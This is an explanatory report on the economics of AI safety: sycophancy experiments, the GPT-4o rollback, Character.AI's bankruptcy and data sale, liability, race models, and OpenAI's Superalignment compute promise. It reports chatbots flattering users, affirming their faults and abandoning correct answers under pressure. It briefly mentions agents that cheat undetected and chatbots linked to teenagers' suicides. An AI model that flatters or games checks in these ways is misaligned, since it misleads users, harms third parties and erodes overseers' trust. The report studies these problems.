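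Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply in which an AI told them they were either right or wrong. In the live experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight exchanges with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

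The table gives the change in participants' average ratings when the AI took their side instead of criticizing them.

| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
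| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

The remaining experiment, with 801 people, used the same imagined quarrels but told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but flattery distorted their judgment just as much when they knew it came from a machine. They often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", so they hadn't recognized the flattery.

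Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the chatbot, which makes it an externality. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

These experiments compared flattery with outright criticism, so people may have preferred flattery partly because they disliked being condemned. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and then chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended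 to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most talked to one of the three AIs about personal matters every other day, and a control group used none. Compared with users of the neutral AI, users of the flattering one found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They also reported being slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with them. The effect is small, and the study was short.

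OpenAI's proposed remedy after the rollback was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. But in this study, users of the flattering AI felt more understood as the weeks passed, so a developer who measured satisfaction with the product for three weeks would have concluded that flattery was working.

### Did the market correct itself?

Defenders of the market can fairly count the GPT-4o rollback as a success. No regulator ordered it, and no court had heard a case. Users complained, OpenAI looked at its own data, and the company withdrew the update within days.

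OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because it had become absurd. People posted screenshots of the worst answers online, where they looked foolish to strangers, even if the people who received them might have enjoyed them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison mentions that several journalists told him they were planning to write about the problem. Ordinary sycophancy doesn't produce such screenshots. One of the eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested was a GPT-4o version from November 2024, months before the bad update, and it drew no comparable outcry. OpenAI removed only the sudden increase in flattery that the public had objected to.

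When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, paying users protested, and the company brought the old model back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. This was not the April version, but many of its admirers valued the same agreeable manner. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Its remaining users were again angry, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

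OpenAI said that its customers' attachment to GPT-4o had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. A warmer model need not be more sycophantic, since it could in principle tell people kindly that they are wrong. When Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content, a warm tone made no significant difference to how participants judged their own conduct.

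A more accurate chatbot might still lose users' approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. One told the model to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the last added nothing. The model then answered factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or different answer. Under this pressure, 81.9% of its answers were correct with the accuracy instructions, compared with 59.6% with no added instructions and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic ones.

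Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions, and another 198 use one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. The final emails were about equally good in every group. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed modest differences.

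The result suggests that developers have little to gain from making models more flattering, but may lose approval by making them less so. Only a paragraph of instructions was needed to improve accuracy, so the alignment tax here is mostly commercial. More than a year after the rollback, an OpenAI model still gave in to users far more often than it needed to.

### Subscriptions and advertising

How much a company gains from flattery depends on how it charges. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each conversation costs the company 2 cents in computing. If flattery leads her to have 200 extra conversations, the company spends $4 more and earns nothing extra, unless the flattery also stops her from cancelling. If she instead uses a free version that earns the company 5 cents in advertising per conversation, the same 200 conversations bring in $10, for a profit of $6.

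A company that sells subscriptions gains from flattery only as far as it keeps people subscribed, while one that sells advertising gains from every additional hour of use. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). Neither the advertisements nor the figures above prove that these incentives made any model more flattering. Subscriptions don't solve the problem, since paying customers got GPT-4o back.

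The incentive to build a flattering chatbot should be weakest when the buyer is not the person being flattered. An employer that buys an AI model to check contracts loses money each time the model agrees with a lawyer's mistake, even if the lawyer likes being agreed with.

### Character.AI

Companion chatbots are at the other extreme, because the conversation is the product. Character.AI lets people create and talk to characters that act as friends, therapists or romantic partners. It had more than 20 million monthly users, many of them under 18.

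In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a breakdown closely tied to his relationship with one of these characters (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). His mother and other families sued. In November 2025, with suits pending, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It settled several of the cases in 2026, so no court decided how far a chatbot's developer is responsible for such a death.

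Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company had faced lawsuits over harm to children, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

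Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing Koebler's reporting, states that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, and that its monthly revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million, even though it introduced advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in 2026. Millions of people liked the product but didn't pay enough to run it, and this would have been true even if it had never harmed anyone.

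The bankruptcy then put users' conversations up for sale along with the company's other assets. State attorneys general asked for nine conditions on any transfer, but a draft sale contract omitted all of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). In November a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the app and its data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale, saying the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

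Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid that Character.ai values at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that adults' chats will move with the platform so they can keep using it, and that no under-18 accounts or data will be transferred. This protects only the minors whose age the company knows. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

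### When liability puts a price on harm

A lawsuit can turn harm to users into a cost for the company. OpenAI has faced this too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A company that expects such suits has a reason to prevent the harm even if its customers are happy with the product. What it expects to pay is roughly

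expected payment = q · min(D, W)

Here D is the damage, q is the chance that the victims sue and prove their case, and W is the most the company can pay, including any insurance. The threat of such payments may have helped persuade Character.AI to restrict minors, although regulators and newspapers were also pressing it.

The value of q is often tiny. Ibrahim and colleagues could detect a fall of 0.19 points in people's satisfaction with their social lives only because they had a neutral group for comparison. Someone using a flattering chatbot at home has no such comparison, and no court would hear a claim for a loss that small. Across hundreds of millions of users, the total loss could still be large. Even after a death, a company can argue that illness or trouble at home was the cause.

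In a large disaster, victims can recover no more than W, the company's worth. Suppose an app worth $45 million does $450 million of damage. Even if every victim wins in court, they recover only a tenth of their losses, and the owners had no financial reason to guard against the other nine tenths. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Character.AI is close to being an example. The cash bid and Disney's payment total $44.7 million, while the company entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Any family that sues now would have to compete with the existing creditors for that money.

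Insurance can raise W and also reward caution before anything goes wrong. Fire insurers charge less for a building with sprinklers, and an insurer could charge a developer less if its chatbot passed a test for sycophancy or handled suicidal users well. But insurers set premiums from records of past losses, which hardly exist for AI, and they can cover only losses they could afford to pay.

Anthropic warns investors about that limit in its share prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of there, so the warning is not a forecast. But if the warning is right, a developer has no more to lose from lawsuits over a catastrophe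 than from lawsuits over an accident just large enough to bankrupt it.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, and suggest that regulators require an audit of a model's behavior before release. An audit can work even when a victim can't prove what caused the harm or the developer has no money left to pay. But someone has to think of the right test, and OpenAI had not done so in April 2025, despite its strong commercial reasons to avoid embarrassment.

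## Models and an experiment on racing and safety

Customers and courts put pressure on one company at a time, but when the pressure comes from rivals, what a company loses by being careful depends on whether the others are careful too. When people ask why anyone keeps building a technology that might end in catastrophe, the stock answer, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that if we don't build it, they will. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this argument mathematically and found that it holds under some conditions and fails under others.

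The solution to these models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. In a race to the bottom, every company might prefer that all of them took more care, but each would lose by taking more care alone.

### A race in which carelessness is faster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

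score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e, which Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

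Companies can have a high e without hating one another. If a rival's victory would bankrupt a company, its shareholders would lose their investment just as they would in a disaster. Their e is below 1 only because they also care about things outside the company.

Suppose that all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s₁. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s₁ − Δ, so its choice is between

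overtaking, worth s₁ − Δ

letting the leader win, worth s₁ · (1 − e)

The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s₁ − Δ ≤ s₁ · (1 − e), which simplifies to s₁ ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

s₁ = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1

Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, if the lead is 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

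In the second case, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to overtake a leader at 0.6, and doing so would be worth 0.3 to it. Losing is also worth 0.3, since the runner-up gets half the value of a success that has a 60% chance, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could overtake at 0.5, which would be worth 0.5, while losing would be worth only 0.4, so the leader would lose the race.

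If the leading team has no advantage over the next, it takes no precautions, however little the teams mind losing. This result is uncomfortable for the AI industry because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How rivals and information change the risk

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than recklessness, because a team gains only one point by abandoning every precaution. The values in the table come from their formulas with µ = 2.

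| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. When capabilities are public, the average lead among n teams is µ/(n + 1), which here is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

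Adding teams can instead lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

Information about capability also tends to increase the danger. A team that knows nobody's capability takes the same precautions whether or not the contest is close, while a leader that sees a rival just behind it gives up nearly all of them. However, private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge if skill matters little and teams don't mind losing much. For two teams with µ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public.

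The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to one another. Real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again, and this changes several of the results.

### When a shared danger ends the race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances on its own at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

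The firms therefore don't pay for safety directly. They pay by waiting, since each firm's profit grows with its own capability A and shrinks with its rival's capability B:

profit = exp(αA − βB), with α larger than β

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. In the simplest case, the risk is a constant λ per year whenever capability is ahead of safety.

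A firm that slows down alone, from full speed to the speed of safety research, gives up growth of (1 − g)α a year. If both firms slow down, each also escapes (1 − g)β of damage from the other's progress, so restraint costs it only (1 − g)(α − β). Comparing these costs with the risk that slowing down removes gives two conditions:

pacing can last if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

racing can last if λ ≤ (1 − g)α

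Pacing here means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 40% a year, β is 30%, and safety research moves at half speed. If the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, the firms race. Above 20%, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Between 5% and 20%, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone if the other will race regardless. The expectation of a race is self-fulfilling in this range, since each firm races because it expects the other to.

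Under pacing, a firm that is ahead may stop and let the other catch up, after which they advance together at the speed of safety research. This works only if safety isn't too far behind. Suppose the risk is 10% a year and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Two level firms would then wait up to about 3.2 years for safety research to catch up. If it needed longer, they would do better by racing, so every year of racing makes a later pause harder to sustain.

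Faster safety research and more patient owners both make pacing easier. The firms consider only their own profits, however. In the example, they would race at a risk of 4% a year, or about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years, even though the rest of society might strongly prefer them to wait.

The firms in the model also agree on how large the risk is. If a company's managers thought, as LeCun does, that talk of catastrophe is badly overstated, they would consider the risk too low for the company to gain from slowing down. Its rival would then have to decide how to respond.

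### Hidden capabilities

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside learns of it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys that capability, making it visible to its rival. During the delay, a firm that breaks an understanding to limit the pace of development can build a lead before the other firm responds.

With the same invented numbers, pacing can hold at a risk of 10% a year if a rival discovers a breach within about 3.3 years. At 6% a year, the limit is only about eight months. A rival that discovers the breach later can still race in response, but by then the cheat has gained enough to make cheating worthwhile. Above 20% a year, pacing can hold however long discovery takes.

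Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's training and safety work. The assessor would shorten the delay by tracking progress inside each company.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about rivals' progress increased the danger. But they modeled a single contest, where a leader who sees a close rival can use that information only to decide how many precautions to drop. When firms have a long relationship, seeing each other's progress also makes cheating less profitable. Competition between frontier developers is closer to a long relationship, although a company that expects its next model to be decisive would behave as if it were in a single contest.

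### More firms and a prize not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* defines AGI as systems that could do a wide range of mental tasks at or beyond human level. In the model, when more firms split the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

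When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of ending in disaster, which gives every firm a payoff of −2, while success gives the winner 1 and the others 0. The expected value of winning is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and that of losing to an equally careless rival is −0.8. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than lose to a rival.

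Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes a similar puzzle between countries. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are accelerating their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan also explains this as a race to be first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in one market and raise it in another. They find that mergers, regulation of resources, ways for firms to bind themselves, and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. A drawback of mergers is that they would reduce competition, which OpenAI credits with preventing a concentration of power.

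In Tsoy's model, where buyers pay for safety, more competitors sometimes make the product safer because firms with fewer accidents have lower costs. No customer pays for safety in these race models, so a new competitor only adds pressure to hurry.

### Why labs hurry

A company might race because it wants its profits sooner, ignores the harm it could do to others, or wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much each reason contributes. It models three labs during a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

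At full speed, each lab puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes the takeoff length and the risk, taking both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If every lab had to put the same share of its computing power into capability research, and that share were chosen to maximize their combined payoff, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

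Another month of delay reduces the total danger by V. A common rule slows all the labs at once, so the month is worth accepting whenever V is at least r, the monthly rate at which the labs discount the future.

A lab deciding alone sees things differently. It counts only its own share of the loss its speed could cause, which is V/N for N labs. Delay also costs it some of its chance of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership. It therefore accepts the month only if

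V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N

or, after multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1)

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Gan sets r at 0.25%, π at one half and κ at 0.075. With that value of κ, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

With three labs, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the harm to other labs for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. A racing lab will therefore wait another month only if waiting reduces the danger by at least 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

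Gan then removes the contest and the neglected harm one at a time to see how much of the difference in catastrophe risk each explains. Each one's share depends on which is removed first and on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the difference, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
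| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the damage it could do gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that damage. The 91% alone is therefore not enough to conclude that rivalry explains nearly everything.

The contest's effect is also large partly because Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two causes, discounting and neglected harm, leave unexplained. This calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because those two causes alone then push labs past half. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the risk from AI, though Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher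 than these general estimates.

The 69-month takeoff is also extreme, because it requires labs to put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, a near halt that no developer has proposed. If the common rule is allowed to delay the end of takeoff by no more than a year, it can lower the risk from 75% to 47% at best.

One lab acting alone reduces the risk less than the common rule does. If it cuts its research to the level of the rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. The risk rises with the number of labs, from 53% for two to 75% for three and 81% for four.

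If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow down as much as under a common rule, because none of them could get ahead. But foreign rivals could also read the findings, and labs have an obvious reason to withhold their best ones.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety audits but not to a limit on speed. Labs in the model gain as much from hurrying after the accord as before it, so it doesn't slow them down. The audits could still help by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by racing faster. The same safety effort under a common rule would cut the risk to 4%.

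The reduction to 54% may even be too pessimistic. In the case that produces this figure, the labs put the remaining 75% of their computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. They can do this because Gan omits customer revenue from their payoff. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon run out of money, so it could not offset extra safety work so freely. However, Gan doesn't examine whether the audits would work, and a company that passed a weak audit might do no extra safety work.

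### An experiment with paid volunteers

All of these models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. Their main analysis covered 338 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 44% came from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

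Each participant acted as a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both participants played Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played Unsafe, that participant earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and participants who tied split it.

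The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In an average game of nine rounds, two participants who always played Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always played Unsafe could expect 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

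At the highest level, players were still strongly tempted to play Unsafe. Against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move would win the whole prize instead of half, with only a 10% risk of a setback. But the rival could also play Unsafe, and once both did, neither could count on staying ahead.

Participants played Unsafe in 56% of their choices whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful. They later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played Unsafe somewhat more often, at 64%. Before the race, every participant chose among gambles of varying riskiness. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

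The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This is how players in a race to the bottom would behave, but participants were also more careful after a rival's Safe move, which gives some support to Amodei's idea of a race to the top.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played Safe, each step one was behind raised that participant's odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the researchers left out each participant's first move, and the effect was in the opposite direction among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival.

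Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings are more likely to be due to chance. In the type of regression they had planned, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

They also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. Players who always chose Unsafe did best at the lowest maximum risk. At a maximum risk of 60%, the best strategy was to begin with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it was to begin with Safe and then copy. The simulation matched the experiment most closely when success had very little influence on which strategies players adopted, so the participants' choices were probably quite noisy.

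Paid volunteers are a poor substitute for companies in several respects. A participant risked a couple of pounds, knew the exact odds of a setback and faced one anonymous rival. A frontier developer doesn't know the odds, can talk to its rivals or ask for regulation, and has a board, lawyers, investors and employees who may resign. These differences could make companies more or less cautious than the participants, since a board may restrain a reckless executive, but investors may also replace a cautious one.

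The setback also harmed only the winner, so the experiment can't show whether shared danger leads to restraint, as Fudenberg and Koh predict. It is more useful as evidence of how people make decisions under rivalry. Even when the rules were clear and caution on both sides would have paid far better, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time.

### When safety also improves the product

The experiment's rules made safe development slower, and most of the models build in the same assumption. *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls the trade-off between safety and performance "inherent". A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, objected that real teams need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. InstructGPT supports the objection, since contractors who compared answers preferred those from its smallest version to those from the far larger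 GPT-3.

The objection is easy to add to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose that each unit of safety costs a team one point of speed but returns b points by making its system work better:

score = c − s + b · s = c − (1 − b) · s

A runner-up now gains less by cutting its precautions. To make up a gap of Δ, it has to reduce its safety by Δ/(1 − b) below the leader's, so the leader can choose

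s₁ = Δ / ((1 − b) · e), again with a maximum of 1

The table shows the leader's safety level for a lead of 0.3.

| Effect of safety on the product | b | Safety level, e = 1 | Safety level, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it less attractive | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Makes no difference | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Returns half of its cost | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Returns 70% of its cost | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

If b is 1 or more, safety work helps a team in the race at least as much as it slows the team down, so cutting it gains nothing. Every team then chooses complete safety, no matter how close the race is or how much it minds losing. The central result of *Racing to the Precipice*, that a narrow lead forces the leader to be careless, no longer holds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that more firms shift resources toward speed would weaken too, because money spent on safety would also help a firm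 win.

The value of b depends on the fault. It is high when a model ignores instructions, because customers notice, and close to zero when an agent cheats without being caught. It can be negative for flattery, since the users in Naveed and Fain's study were less satisfied with the more accurate chatbot. A company can therefore be very careful about one kind of fault and careless about another without being inconsistent.

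Fudenberg and Koh's results don't depend on b, because their firms choose only how far to get ahead of what safety research can handle, not between speed and safety work. In Gan's model, too, labs gain by arriving early, so a lab that has fixed every fault its customers can see still benefits from starting on the next model before its rivals do.

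## OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment research

Unlike the labs in Gan's model, real companies seldom reveal how they divide their computing power. In July 2023, however, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) and promised to spend 20% of the compute it had obtained so far on superalignment, the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people, over a period of four years. Compute means computing power, mostly from graphics chips. Less than a year later, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and people who had worked with it were telling reporters that it never received most of the promised compute.

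### What the team was for

OpenAI expected training with human feedback to fail for superintelligent systems, because people could not reliably judge the answers of systems so much smarter than themselves. It admitted that it had no other way to control such systems. It gave the new team four years to solve the main technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

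The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To trust such a system, the team would need AI tools that help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. It would also need automated searches for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. The researchers would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. Chen and colleagues' research agents, which reduced ten known alignment faults in 2026, are a modest version of the same idea.

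In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligent system. The researchers trained GPT-4 on a much weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than its supervisor but below its full ability.

Customers in 2023 had no reason to pay for this alignment research, and OpenAI kept it separate from its safety work on ChatGPT. But the promise of computing power, which Leike later called "a pretty effective retention tool", was commercially useful because it helped keep researchers at the company.

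### What the team received

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got anything close to 20%, according to six people familiar with it. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could apply for more between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

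In an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's compute at between 1 and 2%. A researcher added that most of it was on the oldest chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

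It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The table applies these readings to an imaginary company that had 100,000 chips on the day of the promise and doubles its stock every year. The percentages in brackets are shares of the chips the company owns by then.

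| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's chips | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Promise means 20% each year | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (5%) | 20,000 (2.5%) |
| Promise means 5% each year | 5,000 (5%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (1.3%) | 5,000 (0.6%) |
| Promise means 1% at first, the rest in year 4 | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (0.5%) | 1,000 (0.3%) | 17,000 (2.1%) |

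Under the most generous reading, the team gets four times as much computing power as under either of the other two. Even then, its share of OpenAI's computing power falls from 20% to 2.5% as the company grows, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023.

On the last reading, a team that got 1% in its first year was on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work. Murati's reported answer makes both defenses hard to believe, because she could have told Leike if the promise had meant 1% for now.

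### What a fixed share costs

The same chips can serve customers, train the next model or test the current one, so these uses compete. While a company has chips to spare, lending 20% of them to alignment researchers costs little more than the electricity. Once demand exceeds supply, giving the researchers a chip means taking it away from another use.

Suppose the same company is using all 100,000 of its chips. Half serve customers, and each of these chips brings in $20,000 a year. The other half are training the next model, which takes six months.

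| Share for alignment | Chips | Sales lost if customers give them up | Delay if the next model gives them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | $40 million a year | 1 week |
| 5% | 5,000 | $100 million a year | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 20,000 | $400 million a year | 4 months |

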